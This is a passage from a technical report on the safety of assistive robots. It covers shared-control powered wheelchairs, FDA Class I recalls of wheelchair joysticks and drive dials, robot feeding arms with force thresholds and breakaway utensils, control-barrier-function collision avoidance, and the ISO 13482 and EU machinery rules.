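Hours of use would not be hard to record. Previnaire and colleagues obtained session lengths and step counts from routine clinical records. Wandercraft reports that more than 150 centres use Atalante X. If 150 centres each used one for two hours a day, 250 days a year, they would accumulate 75,000 hours annually. That is far too few to test a target like aviation's, but testing a looser limit of one serious injury per 10,000 hours would take only 30,000 hours without a serious injury, which the centres would accumulate in less than five months.

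## Powered wheelchairs: unreliable commands and a skipped safety check

A powered wheelchair, unlike a walking exoskeleton, can usually stop without harming its user. The harder problem is determining what the user wants, because tremor, fatigue or a misread brain signal can produce a command to turn when the user wants to go straight. But a chair that ignored every doubtful command would be useless for getting around.

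### Commands the user did not mean

The usual joystick does not work for people with quadriplegia, severe tremor or profound visual impairment, according to *AVD* (2026), a paper on a wheelchair with other controls. Some of them steer with a sip-and-puff device, a straw that registers hard and soft sips and puffs. Its users often send commands by mistake because the same straw controls movement and switches between modes, breath is hard to regulate, and fatigue, stress or saliva in the straw can distort the signal (Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, 2020).

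Their method distinguishes the action a user intended from the one the device measured, and uses Bayes' rule to estimate the first from the second. In an invented example, a soft puff moves the chair forward and a hard puff changes the mode. Given the situation, there is a 90% chance that the user wants to go forward. This user's soft puffs register as hard 20% of the time, and hard puffs register correctly 90% of the time. If the device registers a hard puff, the probability that the user meant a soft one is

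(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 67%.

When the estimate is certain enough, the computer either blocks the command or replaces it with the one the user probably meant. Ten people tried both versions in a simulated navigation task, and the assistance reduced their completion times, mode switches and frustration. Replacing commands worked better than blocking them in computer simulations. But blocking seems more cautious on a real chair, because a mistake leaves the chair where it is instead of moving it in a way the user didn't ask for.

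Brain signals are even less reliable. In *Learning to control a BMI-driven wheelchair for people with severe tetraplegia*, Tonin, Perdikis and colleagues (2022) trained three people to drive with signals recorded from outside the skull, but only two learned to navigate well. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review, describes a robot that chooses its own path while the user's brain response to an unwanted movement acts as a veto. The computer recognised these responses with about 70% accuracy, which may be enough to learn a user's preferences but is far too low for an emergency stop.

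Even a much better interface often makes mistakes during a journey. In *Advancing Assistive Robotics* (2026), 20 patients aged 50 to 80 tried a wheelchair with gesture, voice, eye and joystick control, and the wheelchair carried out about 95% of their commands correctly. If errors were independent, it would complete a journey of 20 commands without an error only 36% of the time.

### Blending the user's choices with the computer's

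In *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019), Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues looked for a way to meet a safety requirement while changing the user's behaviour as little as possible. Their example is a wheelchair that must cross a room to the exit without hitting a robot vacuum cleaner that moves randomly. They divide the room into a grid and describe it as a Markov decision process, the kind of model behind ACAS X. The state is the positions of the chair and the vacuum cleaner, and the actions are moves in four directions.

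The model treats the user as a randomised strategy, σ_h(s, a), the probability that the user chooses action a in state s. The randomness covers both the user's own uncertainty and errors in the interface. To estimate this strategy, the team recorded people steering a simulated chair and applied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals, such as staying away from the obstacle or getting closer to the exit, from people's choices.

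The computer has a strategy of its own, σ_a, and the chair follows a blend of the two:

σ_ha(s, a) = b(s)·σ_h(s, a) + (1 − b(s))·σ_a(s, a),

where b(s) is the user's share of the control in state s, from 0 to 1. Guardrails, the filter on the F-16 test aircraft, averages the commands themselves. On a grid, "up" and "right" have no average, so this method averages probabilities instead. In effect, the chair carries out the user's command with probability b(s) and the computer's command otherwise.

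The specification is

P(no crash before the chair reaches the exit, and it does reach it) ≥ β,

where β is a probability chosen by the designer. Among all the strategies that satisfy this, the program looks for the one with the smallest value of

the largest |σ_h(s, a) − σ_ha(s, a)| over all states and actions.

It picks a limit on this difference, checks whether any strategy within the limit is safe enough, and then tries a smaller or larger limit. Each check halves the range of possible answers, so ten checks find the answer to within 0.001. The designer then chooses b and calculates the computer's strategy from the blending formula.

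*Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu, 2016) gives a small example with two decisions in a row. At each decision, the riskier action goes wrong 60% of the time and the safer one 40%. The bad outcome occurs only if both decisions go wrong. If p is the probability of choosing the riskier action, the probability of the bad outcome is (0.4 + 0.2p)². The specification limits this probability to 21%.

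| Strategy | Riskier action chosen | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Always riskier | 100% | 36% |
| User alone | 50% | 25% |
| Blend | 29% | 21% |
| Always safer | 0% | 16% |

The blend makes the smallest change that meets the limit. If the user has half of the control, the computer can choose the riskier action at most 8% of the time, because the average of the user's 50% and the computer's 8% is 29%. If the user has more than 58% of the control, no strategy for the computer is safe enough, because the user's choices would keep p above 29% even if the computer always chose the safer action.

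### What the method achieved

Five people steered the simulated wheelchair. Cubuktepe and colleagues report detailed results for one of them, on an eight-by-eight grid with one moving obstacle. Without help, this person's strategy had a 54.6% chance of reaching the exit without a crash, below the 70% that the specification required. The program found a blend that met the requirement without changing any probability by more than 0.03. Such small changes are presumably enough because they add up over many moves. The team's earlier method needed changes of up to 0.15.

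The calculation took 31 seconds for this 2,304-state grid and 28 minutes for a larger one with 40,000 states. The method also met a 70% requirement for a simulated surveillance drone that had to avoid restricted zones and enemy aircraft, with no probability changing by more than 0.038.

A wheelchair that may fail on three journeys out of ten is not safe enough to sell. The 70% figure is only an illustration, and the simulated chair was unusually hard to steer, since it went off course on 30% of its moves. A designer could set β much higher if the real chair and room allowed it. The blend's randomness is a more basic drawback. The chair may obey a command once and do something else when the user repeats it in the same place, which could make it hard to learn to drive.

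### If the user changes

The guarantee applies to σ_h, so it is only as reliable as that description of the user. Cubuktepe and colleagues calculate that estimating a user's probability of success to within five percentage points with 99% confidence takes 1,060 demonstrations. The number grows with the square of the precision, so estimating it to within one point would take about 26,500. The abilities of a user with a progressive disease might change before they complete that many.

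In the two-decision example, suppose the user gets tired and begins to choose the riskier action 90% of the time. If the user has half the control, p rises to 49% and the probability of the bad outcome rises to about 25%, the same risk the user had without help before getting tired.

A designer could instead protect against every possible user. If the computer always chooses the safer action and the user has at most 29% of the control, p can never exceed 29%, whatever the user does. To get this robust guarantee, the designer has to cut the user's share of the control from 50% to 29%, even on days when the user is driving well.

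To test changes in the user, Cubuktepe and colleagues altered the probabilities in the drone operator's strategy by up to 0.5 and recalculated the computer's strategy each time. Each altered operator needed only a small correction, but the new computer strategies differed from the original by as much as 0.53. A designer can therefore recalculate the help for a changed user. The team did not report how safe the old help would be with the new user, which matters until someone notices the change. They acknowledge that their method assumes users do not adapt to the assistance.

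Other researchers model the person differently. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes methods that treat the human as an adversary, a partner or an agent with uncertain behaviour. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) learn a simplified model of a car driver from a psychological simulation, then search for a controller that is safe under every behaviour the simplified model allows. Their guarantee also holds only if the driver behaves as modelled. They propose testing the controller against the full simulation and adding any missed behaviour to the simplified model, but the full simulation is still only a model of a driver.

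### A joystick that could skip its neutral check

In July 2025 the Belgian company mo-Vis began correcting a much more ordinary fault in its wheelchair joysticks. The FDA classified the correction as a Class I recall, its most serious category. *Class 1 Device Recall IDMARLITER* (2025), the FDA's database entry for one of the models, explains that timing variations between software tasks could make the joystick skip "the necessary neutral check". The chair could then move unexpectedly if the stick was off-centre when the user switched on the power.

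The violated property is easy to state: after power-up, the chair must not drive until the software has confirmed that the stick is in neutral. In the notation that Hajnorouzi and colleagues use for safety properties, this is

∀□ ¬(driving enabled and neutral not confirmed),

which means that in every possible run, at every moment, the bad combination does not occur. The property does not depend on what the user intends, so engineers can check it without a model of the user.

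The FDA entry does not describe the program, but an invented example shows how such a fault can arise. A joystick's processor runs several tasks, and urgent tasks interrupt less urgent ones. The neutral check needs 12 ms of computing time. A communication task can interrupt it for 5 ms in every 20 ms, and a display task for 10 ms in every 50 ms. The programmer expects the check to finish within 30 ms, so the program lets the chair drive after 30 ms.

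Engineers can calculate the longest time R that the check can take from

R = C + Σ ⌈R/T_i⌉·C_i,

where C is the computing time of the check, C_i is the length of each interruption, T_i is the time between interruptions of that kind, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. They start with R = 12 ms on the right-hand side and repeat the calculation until the result stops changing. This gives 27 ms, then 32 ms, then 32 ms again. In the worst case, the check therefore finishes 2 ms too late, and the chair can already drive. When the display task does not interfere, the check takes at most 17 ms and everything works.

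Testing could easily miss this. If the tasks coincided this way at one power-up in 1,000, 100 tests would have a 90% chance of missing the problem. But among 1,000 chairs, each switched on once a day, the check would come too late about once a day. A chair would move only if its stick was also off-centre at that moment, which would make the fault even harder to notice.

A model checker can search for the fault directly. In UPPAAL, the tool Hajnorouzi and colleagues used, an engineer would describe each task as a timed automaton, a set of states with clocks that limit when the task can move between them. If any permitted combination of task order and delays lets the chair drive without a confirmed neutral position, UPPAAL reports the sequence of events that led there. The engineer could then make the drive task wait for the result of the check instead of a fixed time, so a slow check would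 only delay the start.

The analysis has to include realistic variations in timing. If an engineer gave every task its average duration, the proof would correctly show that the model is free of the fault, but the real wheelchair could still have it. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes a trend towards using such tools to generate correct controllers instead of checking finished ones, but a generated controller would depend on the same timing figures.

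The FDA alert *Electrical Wheelchair Component Correction* reports one injury and no deaths. The fault affected firmware up to version 2.3, and version 2.6 corrects it. The company asked customers to install the update at the joystick's next annual maintenance, so a fault in the most serious recall category could remain on a chair for up to a year. The alert's recommended actions do not include the simple precaution of checking that the stick is centred before switching on.

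### A faulty connection

A month later, Max Mobility/Permobil recalled every SpeedControl Dial for its SmartDrive MX2+, a motor that attaches to a manual wheelchair. According to the FDA's *Recall Alert*, an intermittent electrical connection between the dial and the motor could keep the motor from stopping fully when the user pressed the dial, or start it while the dial was at zero. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Smart Drive MX2 SpeedControl Dial* (2025) lists 25,389 units of one version and gives the cause as "component design/selection".

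No proof about the software could have ruled out this fault, because the signal reaching the program could stop matching the user's hand movements. Engineers can require the program to stop the motor whenever the signal disappears, and can prove that it does. This handles a complete break in the wire, but a bad connection can still produce a signal that resembles a real command. Guarding against that requires better connectors, a second independent signal or a separate switch that cuts the power.

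A change to the dial's circuit board had already led to another Class I recall, which began in December 2024. *Max Mobility / Permobil Announces Worldwide Expanded Recall* reports 781 complaints about the circuit board, including five serious injuries, and 54 complaints that may involve the connection, including two serious injuries. The connection problem had existed since the dial went on sale in April 2022, so the replacement dials from the first recall had it too. This time the company told users to stop using the dial immediately and offered a different type of control.

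### Assisted wheelchairs with disabled drivers

Researchers often test assisted wheelchairs on people who do not need them. *CoNav Chair* (2025), for example, reports significantly fewer collisions when the chair shared control with its driver, but all 21 participants were unimpaired. Their commands probably contained few of the errors that make shared control difficult.

VCHRI's *Revolutionizing powered wheelchair training for spinal cord injury recovery* (2026) describes a system that lets a therapist, rather than a computer, take over from up to 30 metres away while someone learns to drive. Ten people with spinal cord injuries tried it in places that included small bathrooms and a busy supermarket. There were no safety problems, and participants scored well on a driving test afterwards. They attended an average of about eight of the 12 planned sessions, and the team plans larger trials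 to find out how effective the training is.

Loke, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving*, tested computer assistance with four experienced wheelchair users in a busy hospital. They built on LUCI, a commercial accessory that uses sensors to detect obstacles and drop-offs and limits the chair's speed towards them. They added REACT, which acts when LUCI would slow the chair substantially. It compares 21 directions within 60 degrees either side of the user's command and chooses one that is safer but still close to that command. Otherwise it leaves the command to LUCI.

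REACT is deterministic and needs no model of the user, so it avoids two weaknesses of the blended strategies. But Loke and colleagues do not prove that it keeps the chair safe. Three of the four drivers completed the repeated sessions. The table shows the number of collisions, drop-offs and emergency stops by the staff, and in brackets the share of trials that had none.

| Driver and controls | No assistance | LUCI | LUCI and REACT |
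|---|---|---|---|
| Man with ALS, joystick | 3 (94%) | 3 (94%) | 2 (94%) |
| Man with a neck injury, sip-and-puff | 16 (72%) | 9 (83%) | 3 (92%) |
| Man with cerebral palsy and impaired vision, joystick | 33 (55%) | 4 (85%) | 7 (80%) |

Assistance reduced the total from 52 incidents to 16 with LUCI alone and 12 with both LUCI and REACT. It helped the two less safe drivers most, and the skilled driver had little room to improve. With so few drivers, the smaller differences could be due to chance. One member of the team also works for LUCI's manufacturer. The results are still encouraging because these drivers had the kinds of impairment the assistance is meant for.

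The driver with impaired vision rated his own performance highest with REACT but expected to use it least in daily life. Loke and colleagues suggest that the changes of direction disoriented him, and he preferred a setting that redirected the chair less. The wheelchair in *AVD* avoids this problem because its sensors can stop the chair but not steer it. Stopping is more predictable and easier to analyse than steering, but a user who has trouble steering must then get around the obstacle without help.

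The sessions also cast doubt on fixed user models. The same people did the same driving tasks differently from one visit to the next, and two said they had begun to change how they drove to take advantage of the assistance. A strategy learned from one day's driving may therefore describe the same person poorly a week later, partly because the person has adapted to the assistance. Loke and colleagues also saw a benefit that incident counts don't measure. Two participants drove up a van ramp themselves, a task their caregivers normally do for them, and said they felt confident doing it only with the assistance on.

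## Robot arms that feed and help people at home

At least 1.8 million people in the United States need help to eat, according to *An Adaptable, Safe, and Portable Robot-Assisted Feeding System* (Gordon, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024). A robot arm that feeds someone has to bring a fork to the person's lips, and sometimes into the mouth. It therefore cannot be required to avoid contact, unlike a powered wheelchair, which sensors can stop before it touches anything.

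Companies have sold feeding robots for decades, but most have disappeared from the market. Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues suggest in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* that these machines relied too much on fixed movements, dropping food and straining users' necks. Obi, one of the two robots they list as still on the market, is a table-top arm that costs about $8,600 and does not detect the user's face. Research systems add cameras and force sensors and typically cost around $50,000.

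### Limits on contact

The arm that Nanavati and colleagues built has six joints and attaches to a wheelchair or a hospital table. A sensor in the fork measures force, and the controller aborts a movement when the force exceeds a threshold, which is 1 newton (roughly the weight of a small apple) as the fork approaches the face, about 50 newtons while it picks up food, and 4 newtons at other times. The team notes that such low thresholds are far below the maximum forces allowed by the standard for collaborative robots, the industrial arms that work next to people.

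The margin h that defines the safe set is now the permitted force minus the actual force, rather than the distance to the person. Touching the user therefore counts as safe unless the arm presses too hard.

The permitted force has to change during the meal because a fork that stopped at 1 newton could not pierce broccoli. If a software fault left the 50-newton threshold in place while the fork approached the face, the user would lose most of the protection. The switch between thresholds is therefore itself a safety function. Engineers could verify it as they would the neutral check on a wheelchair joystick, by showing that the arm never approaches the face with the higher threshold active.

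### How hard a fork can hit

A threshold determines when the arm begins to stop, and the force can keep rising after that. Suppose the moving arm acts like a mass m at the fork, travels at speed v and meets a head that does not move. The contact behaves like a spring of stiffness k. If the arm keeps its speed for a time t after the force passes the threshold F₀, and then coasts, conservation of energy gives

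F_peak = √((F₀ + k·v·t)² + m·k·v²).

The table uses the published threshold of 1 newton. The other values are invented: a mass of 2 kg, and a stiffness of 20 N/mm for a hard fork and 0.5 N/mm for a soft one.

| Fork | Speed | Peak force, no delay | Peak force, 10 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10 cm/s | 20 N | 29 N |
| Hard | 2 cm/s | 4.1 N | 6.4 N |
| Soft | 10 cm/s | 3.3 N | 3.5 N |
| Soft | 2 cm/s | 1.2 N | 1.3 N |

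At 10 cm/s the arm carries only 0.01 joules of energy, yet the hard fork's force reaches 20 times the threshold even with no delay. Only the slow, soft fork stays close to 1 newton. Brakes and a head that gives way would lower all these figures, but a force threshold also needs a speed limit and some softness. Nanavati and colleagues let users choose the arm's speed near the mouth, so any guarantee about force has to hold at the fastest setting.

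Pressure matters too. A force of 3.5 newtons on four sharp tines with a total area of 1 mm² produces 100 times the pressure of the same force spread over 1 cm² of silicone, but the force sensor gives the same reading in both cases.

### Stopping with a fork in the mouth

For users who can lean forward, the arm holds the fork still at a chosen distance from the mouth, and they lean in to take the bite. Other users need the arm to place the food inside their mouth. For them, an ordinary emergency stop is a poor fallback because it could leave a rigid utensil between their teeth while they are coughing or having a muscle spasm.

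Gordon and colleagues describe four layers of protection, the first of which is mechanical. The utensil is made of silicone, and its holder has a deliberate weak point that breaks under too much force, so that only the soft tip stays in the mouth. This protection works even if the software has crashed.

The second layer is compliant control, in which the arm yields when something pushes on it. While the utensil is inside the mouth, the controller commands limited motor torques instead of speeds, so the user's head can push the arm aside. Outside the mouth, the arm stops when the force reaches the threshold.

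The third layer is software that rejects estimates of the mouth's position outside the range of head movements recorded for that user, and checks for spasms. The team prefers false alarms to missed spasms, which is reasonable when a false alarm only delays a bite. But users might switch off an arm that paused at every swallow, just as the developers of Auto GCAS feared pilots would switch off their system.

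The last layer is an emergency stop button near the user's head. In the version that Nanavati and colleagues tested, a small program called a watchdog checks 60 times a second that the button and the force sensor are connected and that nobody has pressed the button. The arm stops if it receives no "all clear" for half a second. An arm moving at 10 cm/s covers 5 cm in that time, so the watchdog is too slow to limit the force of a contact and can only back up the controller's threshold. Its advantage is that engineers have to verify just one short program.

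Gordon and colleagues report that the breakaway holder has never had to break during a meal. This is reassuring about the other layers, but so far only bench tests can show whether the holder breaks at the right force. For users who cannot move their heads to press the button, an experimenter sat beside the arm with a switch that cut its power. At home, these users would need someone else to do this.

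### Six meals on campus

Nanavati and colleagues tested their arm with five people with motor impairments and with Jonathan Ko, a co-author who is paralysed from the neck down. Each ate one meal in an office, conference room or cafeteria. The users chose a piece of food by tapping a picture of the plate, and could pause or redirect the arm at any time.

| User | Bites eaten | Successful pick-ups | Problems the user solved | Interventions by researchers |
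|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 15 | 79% | 8 | 1 |
| Participant 2 | 24 | 65% | 2 | 10 |
| Participant 3 | 31 | 69% | 7 | 7 |
| Participant 4 | 30 | 88% | 22 | 3 |
| Participant 5 | 23 | 79% | 5 | 1 |
| Jonathan Ko | 14 | 78% | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 137 | 75% | 47 | 24 |

The arm was much better at bringing food to the mouth than at picking it up. It stopped where the user could eat the food on 94% of transfers for the first participant and on every transfer for the others. Four of the five participants, and Ko, were confident that they would remain safe.

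The researchers still had to step in about once every six bites, for example to move the plate, straighten the fork in the gripper or restart the software. None of these problems is dangerous in itself, but each would have interrupted the meal of someone eating alone. A typical bite also took between one and almost two and a half minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities.

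### Meals at home

Ko then used the arm at home for five days and fed himself ten meals, some in bed and some in his wheelchair. The arm completed at least 80% of the transfers by itself in six meals, and at least 80% of the pick-ups in five. Ko steered it through the remaining transfers and pick-ups.

Lighting caused the problem most relevant to safety. Reflections on Ko's forehead made the software detect faces where there were none, and a caregiver once put a cap on him to prevent this. When detection was too unreliable, Ko did not want the arm to approach him automatically, because it might come near his eyes. He solved this himself by changing the arm's resting position so that turning a single joint brought the fork straight to his mouth. He could then feed himself with one button and no face detection.

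This was ingenious, but it created a movement that the developers had not planned. A proof that assumed a working face detector would not have covered that movement, but the force threshold applied no matter who chose the path. This is a good reason to base the guarantee on contact force instead of the camera.

*FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial in which a system that users can adapt by speaking or typing fed two people three meals each at home. According to *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026), a large language model turns the user's request into a change to a structured program of robot actions. This is easier to check than having the model command the motors, because engineers can limit which changes the program accepts.

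Researchers have since used the same system to test when the arm should offer a bite. In *WAFFLE* (2025), a program trained on data from 14 people without motor impairments used wearable sensors to tell the arm when to proceed or stop, and each user could adjust how assertive it was. The team tested it with 15 more people without motor impairments, then with two people who had them. For *Kiri-Spoon* (2025), researchers fitted a redesigned spoon to an Obi and asked people who need help with eating what would make it comfortable.

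Ko's ten meals and the six in the FEAST trial make 16. If none of them caused an injury, the true injury rate could still be as high as 17% per meal, with 95% confidence. To show a rate below one in 1,000, one person would have to eat with the arm three times a day for nearly three years without an injury. Researchers were present during Ko's meals, and one monitored the software. An occupational therapist rated Ko as needing "supervision" with the robot, an improvement on being fully dependent but short of eating alone.

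### Two safe commands and one collision

Home robot arms have to avoid most other objects, including the user's laptop, mouth joystick and drinking glass. Many let the user and a computer share control by averaging the hand positions that each of them wants:

x = (1 − α)·x_user + α·x_computer,

where α is the computer's share. Suppose a glass 8 cm wide stands in the way. The user steers towards a point 10 cm to the left of its centre, and the computer towards a point 10 cm to the right. Both routes are clear, but any value of α between 0.3 and 0.7 sends the hand into the glass.

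Averaging two safe positions is unsafe because the point between them can lie inside an obstacle. Guardrails avoids this by reducing the pilot's share of control to zero at the limit, and the wheelchair blend avoids it by mixing probabilities instead of positions.

Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, therefore put a safety filter after the blend. Every arm of this kind needs a program that calculates which joint angles will put the hand in the desired place. BarrierIK adds the barrier condition to that calculation. If θ stands for the joint angles and Δθ for their change in one control step, the condition for each obstacle is

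∇h·Δθ + γh + βh³ ≥ 0, with h = (distance from the arm to the obstacle) − ε.

Here ε is a safety margin, and γ and β are positive constants that determine how quickly the arm may approach. The distance covers the whole arm, so the filter also protects against the elbow hitting a lamp while the hand is clear.

The team compared BarrierIK with a program that ignored obstacles and one that penalized closeness to obstacles but weighed that penalty against accuracy. In one simulated scene, the arm reached through the openings of a shelf along a path designed to clip the frame. In the other, three obstacles moved slowly around the arm. The table shows averages over 40 runs.

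| Scene and measure | Obstacles ignored | Penalty | BarrierIK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf: collisions | 44.1 | 19.3 | 16.8 |
| Shelf: joint jerk (rad/s³) | 48 | 57 | 66 |
| Moving obstacles: collisions | 13.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Moving obstacles: joint jerk (rad/s³) | 46 | 34 | 54 |

Guler and colleagues report that the arm spent much less time overlapping obstacles with BarrierIK than with the penalty, and that the overlaps were shallower. The number of collisions fell less, and with moving obstacles it was slightly higher, although the runs varied so much that this could be chance. The motion was also jerkier, which would matter to a person being fed.

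### Ten people in virtual reality

Ten people then used hand-held controllers in virtual reality to steer a simulated arm and put three cubes in a basket. They tried all three programs, with and without the computer's help, five times each. A run failed if it reached three minutes or had too many collisions.

Most combinations succeeded about 80% of the time. Sharing control increased collisions when the program ignored obstacles or only penalised closeness, as expected from the example of the glass. BarrierIK reduced collisions when the computer was helping, but the fewest occurred when people used it without that help. The filter therefore seems to have improved safety more than the assistance did.

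One group of participants preferred neither assistance nor obstacle avoidance, and another preferred shared control with BarrierIK. The differences in their ratings were not statistically significant. The participants had an average age of 28, and the team does not mention any with disabilities. People with tremor or limited movement might benefit more from the computer's help.

### Why some collisions remained

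Guler and colleagues give two reasons why BarrierIK did not always keep the arm out of obstacles, as a control barrier function is supposed to. The first is that the theorem behind these functions applies to continuous motion, but the program moves the arm in separate steps and checks a straight-line approximation of each one. The second is that the numerical solver satisfies its constraints only approximately.

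Moving obstacles add another error, because the program does not estimate their speed. The condition limits how fast the arm approaches an obstacle but does not account for the obstacle's own movement toward the arm. This effect was small in the simulation, because an obstacle moving at 2.5 cm/s, the highest speed in the test, travels 0.3 mm between updates at 90 updates per second.

The margin ε should absorb errors of that size, because the filter is designed to keep the arm at least ε from obstacles and the team counted a violation only when the arm and an obstacle overlapped. Some errors must therefore have been larger than the margin. Perhaps the solver sometimes found no joint movement that met every constraint while the arm followed a path through the shelf's frame. To guarantee safety, a designer would need to know how often that happens and add a backup, such as stopping or retreating.

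BarrierIK has not yet controlled a real arm. To deliver food on a feeding robot, it would also have to make an exception for the fork and the mouth, allowing them to touch but limiting the force.

### ISO 13482

No law or standard requires a feeding arm to use a barrier function. The main international safety standard for robots of this kind is ISO 13482 (International Organization for Standardization, 2014), which names three types of personal care robot: mobile servant robots, which might fetch and carry; physical assistant robots, which include wearable devices; and person carrier robots. A feeding arm clamped to a table does not fit neatly into any of these types, although the standard covers personal care robots generally.

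The standard's method starts with a list of hazards in an annex, such as a collision or an incorrect decision by the robot. The manufacturer has to eliminate each relevant hazard or reduce its risk to an acceptable level. The standard also gives requirements for safe design, protective measures and information for users. It allows robots to touch people, but in 2014 it stated that there were no complete, internationally recognised limits for pain or injury from impacts, so manufacturers had to justify their own.

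The standard excludes medical devices. A feeding arm sold as a medical device falls under medical device rules instead, as do the exoskeletons that the FDA has cleared. Two similar arms could therefore need different evidence if their makers claim different uses for them.

ISO is replacing the 2014 edition with a standard for service robots, which covers commercial as well as personal use. The new standard adds material on functional safety, meaning the reliability of the controls that keep a machine safe, and still excludes medical and industrial uses. The draft that ISO (2024) circulated contained no requirements for carrying people, although person carriers were one of the three original types. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval on 24 July 2025, and it was still at that stage in June 2026.

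### Whose behaviour counts as normal?

In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee argues that the revised standard misses the hardest problem. A robot changes what a person does, and the person's reaction changes what the robot does next, so nobody can judge safety by examining the robot alone. Lee accepts that the standard recognises hazards such as unpredictable behaviour, but objects that it has no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for them.

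Lee also asks whose way of walking and whose idea of acceptable risk the standard treats as normal. Lee points out that the working groups do not systematically include older adults, who are often the intended users of care robots.

Ko's week with the feeding arm supports the first argument. He changed his surroundings, his appearance and the arm's movements in response to its mistakes, and a test with a dummy at a table would have revealed none of this. Lee's further claim, that designers cannot narrow the conditions of use without making a home robot useless, applies better to general-purpose humanoids than to a feeding arm, which serves one seated person who eats prepared food and can be useful within those limits.

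ISO's robotics committee does not seem to have replied publicly, but its other work addresses part of the criticism. ISO (2020) published a technical report with safety tests for personal care robots, some for all types and some only for wearable or mobile ones. The report is guidance, so manufacturers do not have to use the tests. The committee also has formal links with ISO committees on assistive products and ergonomics. These links could bring in knowledge about disabled and older users, but they do not put those users on the committee.

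Others share some of Lee's concerns. Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International argues in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* (2025) that standards must guide how robots behave as well as how they are built, and that this needs more research. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), Sárosi reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards or social questions.

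Testers could, in principle, check how a feeding arm interacts with the person it feeds. They could record how people with different conditions cough, turn away, talk and have spasms during meals, then replay these movements with an instrumented head and require the peak force to stay below a limit. The result would depend on whose movements they recorded, so Lee's question about representation is also a technical one.

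### The EU Machinery Regulation

Standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer demands them, so enforcement depends on legislation. In the European Union, Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery is due to replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Before selling a machine, manufacturers will have to assess its risks, meet the regulation's essential health and safety requirements, document how they did so and apply the CE mark.

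Some of the regulation's requirements concern the relationship that Lee describes. Manufacturers must address the dangerous contact and psychological stress that can arise when people interact with a machine or share a space with it. Where relevant, a machine must also respond to people appropriately and communicate its planned actions in a way they understand. The regulation sets these goals but does not specify the maximum force a robot may apply with a fork.

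A manufacturer can meet these requirements by following a harmonised standard, which is one the European Commission has formally recognised for this purpose, or by showing compliance in another way. The revised ISO 13482 could become a harmonised standard, but it would need the Commission's recognition as well as ISO's approval.

The regulation is stricter about machine learning. An independent body must assess a machine if a system with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning performs one of its safety functions. A spasm detector that kept learning from its user would probably trigger this rule if the arm relied on it to prevent injury. A fixed force threshold in ordinary code would not, even if the same arm used a neural network to choose which piece of broccoli to pick up.
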